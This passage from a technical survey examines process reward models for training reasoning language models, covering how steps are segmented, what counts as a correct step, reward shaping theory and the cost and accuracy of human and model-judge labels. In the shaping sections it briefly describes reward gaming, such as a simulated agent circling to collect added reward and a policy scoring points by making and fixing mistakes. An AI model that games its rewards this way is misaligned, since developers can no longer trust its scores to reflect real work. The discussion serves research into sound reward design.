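*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's uncertainty to place step boundaries. It samples solutions, records the probability the policy gave to each token it chose, and ends a step at the least probable 2% of tokens. The 2% figure comes from Daniel Kahneman's work on how much of human thinking is deliberate, which is a loose basis for a setting in a language model. If the policy gives a low probability to the number it writes after "60 − 14 =", a step ends right after that number, whether it is "46" or "44", and the PRM can score that choice.

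Line breaks were poor markers of low confidence. Only 2.7% of the low-confidence tokens in the mathematics data were newlines. Tokens inside mathematical expressions made up 3.85% of the text but 21% of the cut points. In programs, 80% of the cut points fell in comments, although comments accounted for only 19% of the tokens, and most of those comments planned the lines that followed. At least for policies that write comments, this offers a usable answer to the problem of lines that mean nothing alone, because the decisions are made in the comments that plan the code.

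The method also saves money. Programs in the training set averaged 14.4 lines but only 5.69 steps, and Liu and colleagues report that their mathematics data cost less than 70% of what two earlier PRMs needed.

It's less clear that the cuts make a better PRM. Liu and colleagues had several PRMs choose among 64 solutions, reading the scores at different places:

| PRM and base model | Where it scored | Accuracy |
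|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep, Llama | Low-confidence tokens | 90.5% |
| AdaptiveStep, Llama | Five random positions | 90.2% |
| AdaptiveStep, Mistral | Low-confidence tokens | 85.8% |
| AdaptiveStep, Mistral | Five random positions | 87.0% |
| Math-Shepherd, Mistral | Line breaks | 86.5% |
| Math-Shepherd, Mistral | Five random positions | 86.2% |

Random positions did about as well as carefully chosen ones, and the PRM from *Math-Shepherd* performed similarly with the same base model. Liu and colleagues take the small differences as a sign that their PRM generalises well. But they also suggest that for ranking short, finished solutions, it hardly matters where the scores are read.

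A better test of fine cuts is to let the PRM choose single tokens while the policy generates text. The Mistral-based AdaptiveStep PRM raised one policy's score on grade-school problems from 77.1% to 77.3%, while the *Math-Shepherd* PRM lowered it to 75.7%. On harder problems, *Math-Shepherd* did better, raising the score from 25.0% to 27.6%, compared with 26.8% for AdaptiveStep. The Llama-based AdaptiveStep PRM scored higher on both sets of problems, at 79.5% and 28.6%. The PRMs also differ in their training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of the cutting rule.

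All these solutions came from small models that write short answers. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tried a similar rule on reasoning models, splitting the text wherever the model's uncertainty about the next token passed a threshold. The pieces were so short that the experiment needed a minimum step length of 200, and the method's final design went back to splitting at blank lines to keep paragraphs whole.

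### PRMs for long reflective traces

Another reply is to keep splitting traces at blank lines but change the PRM's training data. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, point out that most PRMs were trained on tidy final answers, whereas a reasoning model first writes a long trace that branches and revises itself. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model had written for 1,000 problems, split them at blank lines, scored the steps with Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM, and averaged the scores. The scores for the two models overlapped heavily, and separated more clearly when the PRM scored only the final answers. This is suggestive, but nobody had established how much the two sets of traces differed in quality.

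A second test has a clearer measure of success. Each PRM picked 1,000 of 59,000 traces, and Zou and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each selection. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 68.4% with randomly chosen traces and 77.0% with traces that Qwen's large PRM chose by reading the thinking. When that PRM read only the final answers, accuracy was 77.8%, a difference of four problems in 500. So an ordinary PRM that split traces at blank lines could still find useful information in messy ones, though traces selected by people gave higher accuracy (78.8%).

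Their own PRM has 7 billion parameters and learned from 10,000 traces with their final answers. The target score for each step of a trace combines three things:

- how similar the step is to the corresponding step of the final answer
- how sound GPT-4o judges it to be
- how well it follows from the step before

The whole trace gets a separate score. GPT-4o extracts the trace's overall strategy, and the score is how often a policy solves the problem by following that strategy. The model fine-tuned on traces chosen by this PRM scored 84.8%.

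Deciding what counts as a step is still a problem for the similarity score. Zou and colleagues assume that the trace and the final answer have the same number of steps, and their formula compares step $t$ of one with step $t$ of the other. A trace that includes two failed approaches before the right one won't line up with an answer that presents only the right one. Zou and colleagues include the judge's score partly to avoid penalizing useful steps that don't resemble the answer.

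They also ran a small-scale comparison of GRPO with a rule-based reward alone and GRPO with a PRM added, which the developers' reports don't include. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The first row gives DeepSeek's own figures for that model before any reinforcement learning.

| Reward | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
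| None (DeepSeek's figures) | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Rule-based only | 50.2% | 89.6% | 47.1% |
| Rule-based and Qwen's 7B PRM | 51.2% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Rule-based and ReasonFlux-PRM | 54.6% | 94.8% | 51.6% |

The new PRM raised scores by 4 to 5 points on each test over the rule-based baseline. But that baseline ended below the figures DeepSeek had published for the untrained model. Different test settings could explain that, or the baseline run may have gone badly, in which case the gains over it are weaker evidence that the PRM helps.

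Zou and colleagues average the step scores, add the score for the whole trace, and combine the result with the outcome reward to get one number per response. Every token in a response then receives the same advantage. The experiment therefore supports using a trained model to grade reasoning traces, but it doesn't test the original argument for PRMs, which was that training the policy with feedback on individual steps helps.

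### Turns in agent tasks

Steps have more natural boundaries in agents. A turn ends when the model calls a tool, so the boundary doesn't depend on how the text is laid out. The tool's output, such as a passing test or an empty search result, is also evidence about the turn. Agents also have a greater need for intermediate feedback, because an agent may take fifty turns to fix a bug and a single reward at the end can't show which turns mattered.

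MiniMax, a Chinese developer, adopted process rewards when it trained its M2.5 model in early 2026. It used them to monitor the quality of the model's output throughout a run, and added a reward for finishing tasks quickly. *Forge*, MiniMax's account of the training system, reports more than 100,000 different agent set-ups and environments, and contexts of up to 200,000 tokens.

This is a counterexample to the idea that developers have given up on process rewards altogether. It's weaker evidence for PRMs as DeepSeek and Qwen use the term, since monitoring quality doesn't necessarily involve judging whether each step is correct. A fixed program that penalised malformed tool calls would also be a process reward, and it wouldn't require defining a reasoning step. The speed reward doesn't use steps at all, since it depends on the time a whole run takes, according to *MiniMax M2 Technical Report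 Notes*. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) also describes training tasks that provide a workspace for running code and reward the finished product, so checks on the outcome kept an important role.

Counting turns as steps has the same problem. An agent that sends five commands at once takes one turn where a more cautious agent takes five, and fifty turns at 0.95 each multiply to just 0.08. Turns also depend on one another. When MiniMax removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns, performance fell consistently, most of all in software engineering and deep search. A verifier that saw only the current turn would lack the same information. Reading a file may look like a wasted turn until the agent uses what it found twenty turns later.

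## What makes a step correct

After deciding where each step ends, a developer still has to define a good step. DeepSeek's second objection was that it's hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Checking the mathematics is laborious, and "correct" is also ambiguous because a PRM's step score can stand for at least three different quantities.

### Validity, value and progress

A step is *valid* if it is sound reasoning given what came before. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as an error if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from the preceding text. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators a longer list of errors: wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. Experts can disagree about missing justifications, since a step that one finds obvious may look like a gap to another.

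A step score can also stand for the value after the step (the policy's chance of success from there) or for *progress*, which is the change in value across the step:

$$\text{progress}_j = V(q, s_1, \dots, s_j) - V(q, s_1, \dots, s_{j-1})$$

The value before a step is the policy's average success over all the steps it might take next, so progress equals the step's advantage. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a process reward should measure progress.

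The egg problem from the first section shows how the three can differ. The values here are invented.

| Step | Valid? | Value before and after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60 is an even number." | Yes | 0.80, 0.80 | 0 |
| "Every box of anything holds 12, so 5 × 12 = 60." | No | 0.70, 0.80 | +0.10 |
| "60 − 14 = 44." | No | 0.80, 0.60 | −0.20 |
| "Check: 44 + 14 = 58, so it should be 46." | Yes | 0.60, 0.95 | +0.35 |

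The remark about even numbers is valid but doesn't help solve the problem. The claim about boxes is false, but it does no harm because the boxes in this problem do hold 12. The subtraction is wrong, but the policy soon corrects it.

A step's value and progress depend on which policy continues the solution, but its validity doesn't. A weak policy might have a value of 0.02 even after ten flawless steps of an olympiad solution. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team distinguish PRMs from value models. Labels from sampled completions measure value, so they argue that a PRM trained on those labels follows the principles of a value model.

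Some researchers use progress as a substitute for validity. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests ordinary reward models on ProcessBench by comparing the score at the end of each step with the score at the end of the previous one. A large enough drop is counted as an error. This method would catch the bad subtraction but probably miss the false claim about boxes.

### Kimi's argument against value functions

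The thought experiment in *Kimi k1.5* about two possible next steps runs as follows:

1. The policy has written part of a chain of thought and could take either of two next steps. One leads directly to the right answer, and the other contains errors.
2. An oracle value function, which always knew the true probability of success, would give a higher value to the good step.
3. Standard credit assignment would therefore give the erroneous step a negative advantage and make it less likely.
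4. But exploring the erroneous step is "extremely valuable" for learning to write long chains of thought.
5. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the policy can learn trial and error from the erroneous step, as long as it recovers.

The first three premises are right, but their contrast with the last one wrongly suggests that an outcome reward wouldn't penalize the erroneous step. Some invented numbers show that it would.

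Suppose the two steps are equally likely, and the policy succeeds 90% of the time after the good step and 30% of the time after the bad one. The value before the choice is then 60%. Suppose also that after the bad step, the policy corrects the mistake a third of the time and then succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it always fails.

The exact advantage of the bad step is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Under an outcome reward with the same average subtracted, a solution containing the bad step gets +0.4 when it succeeds and −0.6 when it fails. Its average is

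$$0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times (-0.6) = -0.3$$

The outcome reward penalises the error exactly as much on average. The same calculation works for what happens next:

| What the policy does | Exact advantage | Outcome reward minus 0.6, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the good step | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Takes the bad step | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Notices the mistake afterwards | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Misses the mistake afterwards | −0.3 | −0.6 |

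The gap between noticing and missing is 0.9 in both columns, even though the values in the last two rows differ between the columns. Only the gap matters, because it is a standard result in policy-gradient theory that subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the choice leaves the expected update unchanged. Both columns therefore push the policy in the same direction, away from the error and towards noticing it.

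The result carries over to Kimi's training algorithm, which weights each solution by its reward minus the mean reward of all the samples for that problem. Those samples start from the beginning of the problem, so their mean may not be 0.6, the value at this choice, but the result holds for any constant. The match isn't exact, because the algorithm also adds a regularisation term and uses samples from a slightly older policy. Setlur and colleagues make the general point that adding the policy's own advantages as step rewards makes the expected update larger than using outcomes alone, but doesn't change its direction.

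The two methods do differ in how they treat a single solution. If the policy takes the bad step, detects the mistake and succeeds, the outcome reward gives every token +0.4, including those containing the error. Exact advantages also add up to +0.4, but they assign −0.3 to the error, +0.6 to detecting it and +0.1 to finishing correctly.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu et al., 2026) describes an ideal form of credit that supports this reading. It compares how likely a choice was in advance with how likely it is given the outcome. Here, the bad step appears in half of all solutions but only a quarter of the successful ones (0.15 out of 0.6). The ideal credit would therefore lower the probability of the bad step even in a solution that recovered from it.

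They also found signs that giving every token the same credit is wasteful. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only some of the tokens in successful solutions. Training on tokens where the model was more confident than average took 5.5 times as many updates to reach the same AIME 2024 accuracy as training on tokens where it was less confident.

### Where the argument is stronger

Kimi's argument is stronger against fixed validity labels. If the policy learns to notice 95% of its mistakes, its chance of success after the bad step rises to 0.855, and the exact advantage of that step shrinks to about −0.02. A validity label would still mark the step as wrong, with the same penalty as before. If the labels also count everything after the first error as incorrect, as in the work by Uesato and colleagues, the policy gets no more reward for noticing the mistake than for missing it.

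The argument also applies when values are badly estimated. A value network trained mostly on short solutions might have learned that solutions don't recover from mistakes. It could then assign 0.1 both after the mistake and after the correction, so the correction would get no credit. The Kimi team's example rules out such errors by assuming an oracle, but nobody has one in practice.

The team has another reason to value exploration. It says its main goal is to give the model problem-solving strategies that help on test problems, and that high accuracy on the training problems is secondary. Practice at recovering from mistakes may well help more on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones, but an outcome reward on the training problems doesn't include a bonus for this benefit either.

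Kimi's full reward discourages detours. To stop answers from growing too long, the team added a length reward. Before weighting, it gives +0.5 to the shortest of a problem's sampled solutions and −0.5 to the longest, if they are correct. A solution that makes a mistake and recovers will usually be longer than one that goes straight to the answer. The team found that the length reward could slow early training, so it added that reward only later.

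### Which step rewards leave the goal unchanged

The problem of adding intermediate rewards is much older than language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which rewards a developer can add without changing which policy is best. Their answer uses a *potential*, which is any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state. For a reasoning model, the state is the text so far. The safe reward for moving from one state to the next is the difference

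$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually 1 for reasoning tasks. They also proved that this form is necessary. Any other added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the developer knows more about the task.

With $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the rewards sum to the last potential minus the first. A detour that lowers the potential by 0.3 and then restores it gets a total reward of zero. Value is a natural choice of potential, and it makes the reward for each step equal to progress, the change in value over that step.

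If every valid step earns a point, the points add up instead of canceling, so the policy can collect one for "60 is an even number" and another for "60 is divisible by 5". Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the 1999 paper include the example of a simulated bicycle rider that learned to go in circles because this let it keep collecting the added reward.

The theorem covers only the best possible policy, not how quickly training will find it. It also requires every final state of a solution to have the same potential, for example zero, because the total added reward includes that potential. Otherwise the policy gets extra reward for finishing in states whose potential is too high.

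This matters for Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, who apply the theorem to reasoning steps. Their model estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ enters a "wrong state" given that the earlier steps didn't. They use the logarithm of the probability that the solution is still on track as the potential, which gives the step reward

$$r_t = \log(1 - h(t))$$

These rewards add up to the logarithm of the model's estimate of the probability that the finished solution is right. Training without an answer check, which they present as an advantage of the method, would therefore make the policy maximise a learned estimate. The theorem doesn't protect against errors in that estimate.

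Under one definition, a state is wrong if the solution can no longer reach the right answer from it. An error such as "44 eggs left" therefore doesn't make the state wrong if the policy goes on to correct it. This avoids penalising errors that the policy can fix, but it also leaves no way to reward the fix, because $h(t)$ can't be negative and so the reward for a step is never above zero.

### Measuring progress with a different policy

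Setlur and colleagues share Kimi's premise that a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. They still recommend step rewards, but they measure progress with a separate policy, the *prover*. Each step's effective reward is

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s, a)$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the probability that the trained policy $\pi$ succeeds after step $a$, $A^{\mu}$ is the step's progress under the prover $\mu$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress term.

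A prover that is very strong or very weak shows almost no progress for any step. The strong one can solve the problem from almost anywhere, even after a useless restatement of the question or a bad step, and the weak one fails from everywhere. Setlur and colleagues had good results with provers that draw several solutions from the policy and keep the best.

To see why this can help, suppose that on a hard problem the policy succeeds 2% of the time after one step and 10% after another, a difference of only 8 percentage points. A prover that gets eight tries and can recognise a right answer succeeds 15% and 57% of the time ($1 - 0.98^8$ and $1 - 0.9^8$), a difference of 42 points.

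Setlur and colleagues reported that, with Google's Gemma 2 models, reinforcement learning using these rewards was over 6% more accurate than with an outcome reward model and needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier PRMs trained on automatic labels had gained only 1 to 2%. This is some of the better evidence that step rewards can help in training. However, it dates from October 2024, before DeepSeek and Kimi reported long chains of thought. The rewards also measure progress, so the result doesn't show that validity scores would have the same effect.

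### Right answers with wrong steps

Neither progress nor outcome rewards penalize an invalid step if it doesn't affect the chance of a right answer. Such steps are common on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team sampled solutions from their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, randomly picked some with correct answers, and checked the reasoning by hand. The table compares their results with the ProcessBench annotations, which cover solutions by twelve models.

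| Problem set | Right answers with a wrong step, one Qwen model | Right answers with a wrong step, ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 11.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.4% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 43.4% | 51.8% |

Both studies come from the Qwen team, but *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) found a similar pattern on olympiad-level problems. Models gave 117 correct answers to 146 problems, and human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 58 of those answers. In one group of problems, none of the 13 correct answers had sound reasoning.

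Zheng and colleagues took the ProcessBench figures as evidence of an underlying limitation of reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. An error that leaves the final answer correct doesn't matter to a developer who wants only that answer, but it does matter if people will read the reasoning or rely on it as a proof. Of the three quantities, only validity reflects such errors.

But the PRMs available in early 2025 often missed these errors. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven of them on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have right answers but wrong steps. The table shows their results for five of the PRMs, and the last column, calculated from those results, pools all the solutions.

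| PRM | Errors found, average of four problem sets | Errors found, all 521 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| Skywork, 7B | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen base model, human labels, 7B | 38.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen's improved PRM, 7B | 53.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen's improved PRM, 72B | 58.1% | 65.6% |

The average gives the grade-school set a quarter of the weight even though it has only seven solutions. Skywork's PRM found the error in four of them, which accounts for much of its lead over Math-Shepherd. All nine PRMs that Qwen compared with its improved ones averaged below 40%, and even the largest PRM missed about a third of the errors.

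When the Qwen team trained the same base model on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels from sampled completions, the resulting model found 3.8% of the errors on average, compared with 38.2% for the version trained on human labels. One would expect this gap if the sampled labels measure a step's value rather than its validity, since the policy can often reach the right answer after a harmless mistake.

### Scoring steps after the first error

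Even a strict definition of validity doesn't settle how to label the steps after the first mistake. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a solution calculates x = 2 when it should be x = 3. The algebra that follows may obey every rule, but it uses the wrong number. They avoided the question by asking only for the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* instead labels the whole solution up to each step, so once one step is wrong, every later label is also "incorrect". When training their early PRMs, Zhang and colleagues removed all the steps after the first one labelled incorrect.

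These choices make sense for short solutions that never look back. In a long chain of thought, they would leave a PRM with nothing useful to learn from a correction. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, propose two rules for labelling later steps:

- **Error propagation:** a step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect.
- **Error cessation:** a step that fixes the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is correct.

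In the egg problem, "60 − 14 = 44" and "44 ÷ 2 = 22" would both be incorrect, but "44 + 14 = 58, so it should be 46" would be correct, as would "46 ÷ 2 = 23". Noticing a mistake now earns a better score than missing it, which answers part of Kimi's concern. Adding up the labels as rewards would still be unsafe, because a policy could earn extra points by making mistakes and correcting them.

To show that existing PRMs had a problem, Yang and colleagues compared two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the model later corrected. They measured how often each PRM judged the solution correct:

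| PRM | No errors | Errors later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's improved PRM, 7B | 98% | 88% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 79% | 27% |
| Skywork, 7B | 93% | 59% |

A PRM trained to reject everything after the first error is working as intended when it rejects a solution with a corrected error, though they treat the lower scores as failures. The high score for Qwen's PRM is also ambiguous, since it might have detected the corrections or missed the errors.

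Yang and colleagues had a language model label steps using their two rules, then trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million examples. On a test of individual steps, the new PRM had an F1 of 0.828, and the next best, Qwen's PRM, had 0.768. This F1 combines precision and recall on correct steps, unlike the ProcessBench score. About 37% of the steps that Qwen's PRM marked correct were wrong, while Math-Shepherd's PRM marked only 38% of the correct steps as correct. If the test labels follow the same two rules, the new PRM had an advantage, because the others were trained on different definitions of a correct step.

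The PRMs can also be compared by final answers, which don't depend on those rules. Choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the new PRM reached 81.6%, and the next best reached 77.8%. On AIME 2024, the new PRM and Math-Shepherd's each got 8 of 30 problems right. When the PRMs instead chose each next step from eight candidates, the new one led by only one percentage point on MATH-500.

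*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses later corrections to fix the labels of earlier steps. It prompts a model judge to read ahead for signs of self-correction and decide whether the correction addresses a flaw that began in the current step. If the policy writes "44 eggs left" and later corrects it to 46, the judge can mark the original subtraction as wrong, even though the solution ends with the right answer. This can improve the training data, but a PRM that guides a search has to score the subtraction before any correction exists.

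## Labels from people and from model judges

After defining a correct step, a developer still has to label hundreds of thousands of steps, using either people or a language model. DeepSeek objected to both, writing that labels from models might not be good enough and that labelling by hand doesn't scale.

### How OpenAI made PRM800K

Doctoral students in mathematics and physics were among the people who labelled PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) recalls that the team spent a long time working out how to recruit them, and found students who wanted something like a teaching assistant's job for slightly better pay.

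Each labeller saw a problem, its correct final answer, and a solution by a model based on GPT-4, with one step per line. The team withheld worked solutions so as not to bias labellers towards one method. There were three labels:

- **Neutral:** the step is correct and reasonable in context, and any calculation in it is easy to verify.
- **Positive:** the step meets the same conditions and also makes progress.
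- **Negative:** anything else.

Under these rules, "60 is an even number" would be labeled neutral in the egg problem, and "60 − 14 = 44" would be labeled negative. A correct step would also be labeled negative if it contained a calculation that is hard to check.

At first, labellers rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow, because solutions often contained long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress. The team soon switched to having labellers rate complete solutions and stop at the first negative step. About 95% of the data comes from this second phase.

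The team collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After it removed labels from quality checks and unfinished tasks, it had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Uesato and colleagues had used 9,856 labels for grade-school problems, roughly one-eightieth as many.

To get more from each label, the team mostly chose solutions that its current PRM rated highly even though their final answers were wrong. It did this over ten rounds, retraining the PRM between them. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions at random took about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same result as choosing them in a similar way to this.

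The finished PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. It also helped a little outside mathematics. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, it scored 80.0% on a chemistry exam and 86.7% on a physics exam, compared with 71.7% and 82.2% for majority voting. The chemistry exam had 60 questions and the physics exam had 45, so the PRM got five more questions right in chemistry and two more in physics.

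### How often people get the labels wrong

According to *DeepSeekMath*, about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are incorrect, despite the labellers' training. The paper's footnote cites a comment on the dataset's GitHub page, and the paper reports no audit of its own.

It also leaves unclear whether the 20% refers to labels or to solutions. The average solution has about eleven labels. If each label had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about 9% of solutions would have no wrong labels ($0.8^{11} \approx 0.09$). If instead 20% of solutions contained a wrong label, the error rate per label would be about 2% ($0.98^{11} \approx 0.80$).

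The screening test was consistent with either rate. Before the second phase, labellers marked 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The team later mixed 10 to 20 more such problems into each round and removed labellers whose work got too much worse.

Even careful annotators disagree, as Zheng and colleagues found with the experts who labeled ProcessBench. Uesato and colleagues had people label their validation set twice, then settled the disagreements themselves.

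Human labels have been good enough to train on. In the Qwen team's comparison, a process reward model (PRM) trained on the human-labeled PRM800K dataset was better at finding errors than PRMs trained on much larger sets of automatic labels.

### Labelling long solutions to hard problems

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent measure of how much effort labelling takes. It uses 80 problems, most of them asking for proofs or other open-ended answers, from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, labelled every step with the official solutions for reference, and three rounds of review followed.

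Labeling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. The table applies that rate to larger jobs.

| Labelling job | Steps | Hours at 16 minutes per step |
|---|---|---|
| One solution of PRM800K length | 11 | 3 |
| One chain of thought with 300 steps | 300 | 80 |
| A dataset the size of PRM800K | 800,000 | 215,000 |
| 75,000 chains with 300 steps each | 22.5 million | 6 million |

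The last job would take 3,000 people a year. A training set needs less review than a test set, and easier steps take less time. But even at a tenth of the time per step, the job would take 600,000 hours.

Stopping at the first error saves much of this work when solutions are short and direct, but less when the corrections need labels too.

The time needed to label each step may also grow with the length of the solution, since any step can depend on any earlier one. An eleven-step solution has 55 pairs of steps, and a 300-step chain has 44,850. No labeller would check every pair, but they would have to keep track of which results are still valid after the model abandons an attempt.

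Lightman similarly said in 2023 that the cost of human data grows in proportion to the amount, and that people who can assess solutions to IMO problems in order to label them are hard to find and expensive. DeepSeek's claim about manual labels therefore looks right for training sets of long, advanced reasoning. People can still label a few thousand steps to test a verifier or audit automatic labels.

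### How a model judge labels steps

A *model judge* is a general language model prompted to check a solution. A developer gives it the problem and the numbered steps, asks whether each step is correct, and records the answers as labels. The judge needs no extra training, and the method works for proofs because it doesn't require a known final answer.

OpenAI was already substituting model labels for human ones in 2023, because human labels were too expensive for a controlled comparison of process and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues had their large PRM label the training data for smaller ones, and they counted a step as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being wrong.

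Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team used a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge the steps of 860,000 solutions. They also measured how well several models judge the solutions in ProcessBench, which gives a good picture of the position in January 2025:

| Judge | Reasoning model? | Errors located, grade school | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Average F1, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
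| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | No | 62.8% | 36.6% | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | No | 70.0% | 45.2% | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Yes | 81.6% | 55.7% | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 88.9% | 74.8% | 87.9 |

The judge that the Qwen team used for labelling missed the first error in nearly two-thirds of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini did much better, but it was itself a reasoning model, and the best open reasoning model in the table was well behind it. Developers therefore already needed a reasoning model to get good step labels for building one, so DeepSeek had good reason at the time to doubt automatic labels.

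Open reasoning models soon became good enough to label data for the next model. In tests by Feng and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 came within five points of o1-mini's score. Yang and colleagues, who used model judges to label long reasoning chains that include corrections, acknowledged that the judge's ability limits the accuracy of the labels, but they expected better open reasoning models to reduce the problem.

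### Judging olympiad proofs

Verifiers do worse on harder mathematics than their ProcessBench scores suggest. Pandit and colleagues used their olympiad solutions to test 29 verifiers on two separate tasks, finding the first error and labeling every step. They scored both tasks with the kind of F1 score that ProcessBench uses.

| Verifier | ProcessBench, first error | Hard2Verify, first error | Hard2Verify, every step |
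|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 2.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen's improved PRM, 72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.5 | 45.4 | 62.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open, from OpenAI) | – | 60.6 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 | 85.8 |

Random guessing on each step would score 50 in the last column. Qwen's large PRM and the model that had labelled data for that column both score below 50.

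The weak judges fail by approving almost every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result after proving it for a single input, and an open 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance accepted the step. A process reward model trained on such labels would learn to accept unsupported claims, and more labels from the same judge wouldn't correct the bias.

Pandit and colleagues are more optimistic about models checking their own solutions. For each problem, they compared the share of steps that a model got right with the share that it then judged correctly. The second share was usually higher, and they conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. This is a lenient test, though, because the two shares would be equal even if the model approved every step. A higher second share means only that the model flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

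The strong judges GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed more errors in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro than in solutions by any other model tested. A model that judges its own solutions during training may therefore miss the mistakes it is most prone to make.

DeepSeek's doubt about automatic labels therefore largely no longer applies to school and ordinary competition mathematics, but in October 2025 it still applied to most open models judging olympiad proofs. Even GPT-5 mislabelled about 13% of steps when sound and flawed steps are weighted equally. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what judges can do now.

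### Reasoning before scoring, and what it costs

Unlike a standard PRM, a *generative verifier* writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so a developer can make it more accurate by letting it write more. When Pandit and colleagues switched gpt-oss-120B from the low to the high reasoning setting, its score for labelling every step rose from 61.5 to 74.6, and the score for gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9.

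Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments from gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking is a sequential task, so thinking longer about each step helps more than making several rushed attempts. A vote also can't remove an error that most of the attempts share.

The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model judge finds the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8 when it had to label every step and 52.5 when the prompt asked directly for the first error. The ByteDance model scored lower when it had to label every step (33.6 against 45.2).

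Unlike a standard PRM, which writes no tokens, the more accurate judges could write up to about 32,000 per solution. The solutions averaged 9.3 steps, so the limit was about 3,400 tokens per judged step. Labelling 800,000 steps at that limit would take under 3 billion tokens, a plausible one-off cost for a large developer and far more practical than 215,000 hours of expert work.

To supply rewards during training, such a judge would have to read every new solution. If it wrote as much as the policy did, the run would generate roughly twice as much text.

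### Labels from a proof checker

A formal proof checker can label steps without relying on a judge's opinion. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of an ordinary written proof with a line in Lean and labels the step by whether Lean accepts that line. The accuracy of the labels depends on the translation. In one example, a step uses the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but the Lean line refers to the relevant theorem in a form that the installed library doesn't accept. The procedure therefore records a misapplied theorem even though the mathematics is sound.

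The resulting verifier was also trained on a different definition of an error from the one ProcessBench uses. LeanPRM's labels mark the first unjustified step, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. At three successive checkpoints, the verifier flagged a step before the reference error 158, 236 and 379 times. The paper suggests that this difference may explain most of the verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but it doesn't test this, and the training data also changed between the first two checkpoints.

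### Other subjects

Outside mathematics, there is less reason to trust automatic step labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for models that search for documents and then answer a question, using the reasoning model QwQ-32B to judge the steps. The researchers labelled 50 runs by hand, and their labels matched the model's on 84% of steps.

A second check, with a frontier model as the auditor, shows where the disagreements are. It measures agreement with *kappa*, which is 1 when two labellers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

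| Type of step | Agreement with the frontier model (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Giving an answer | 0.82 |
| Searching | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 0.12 |

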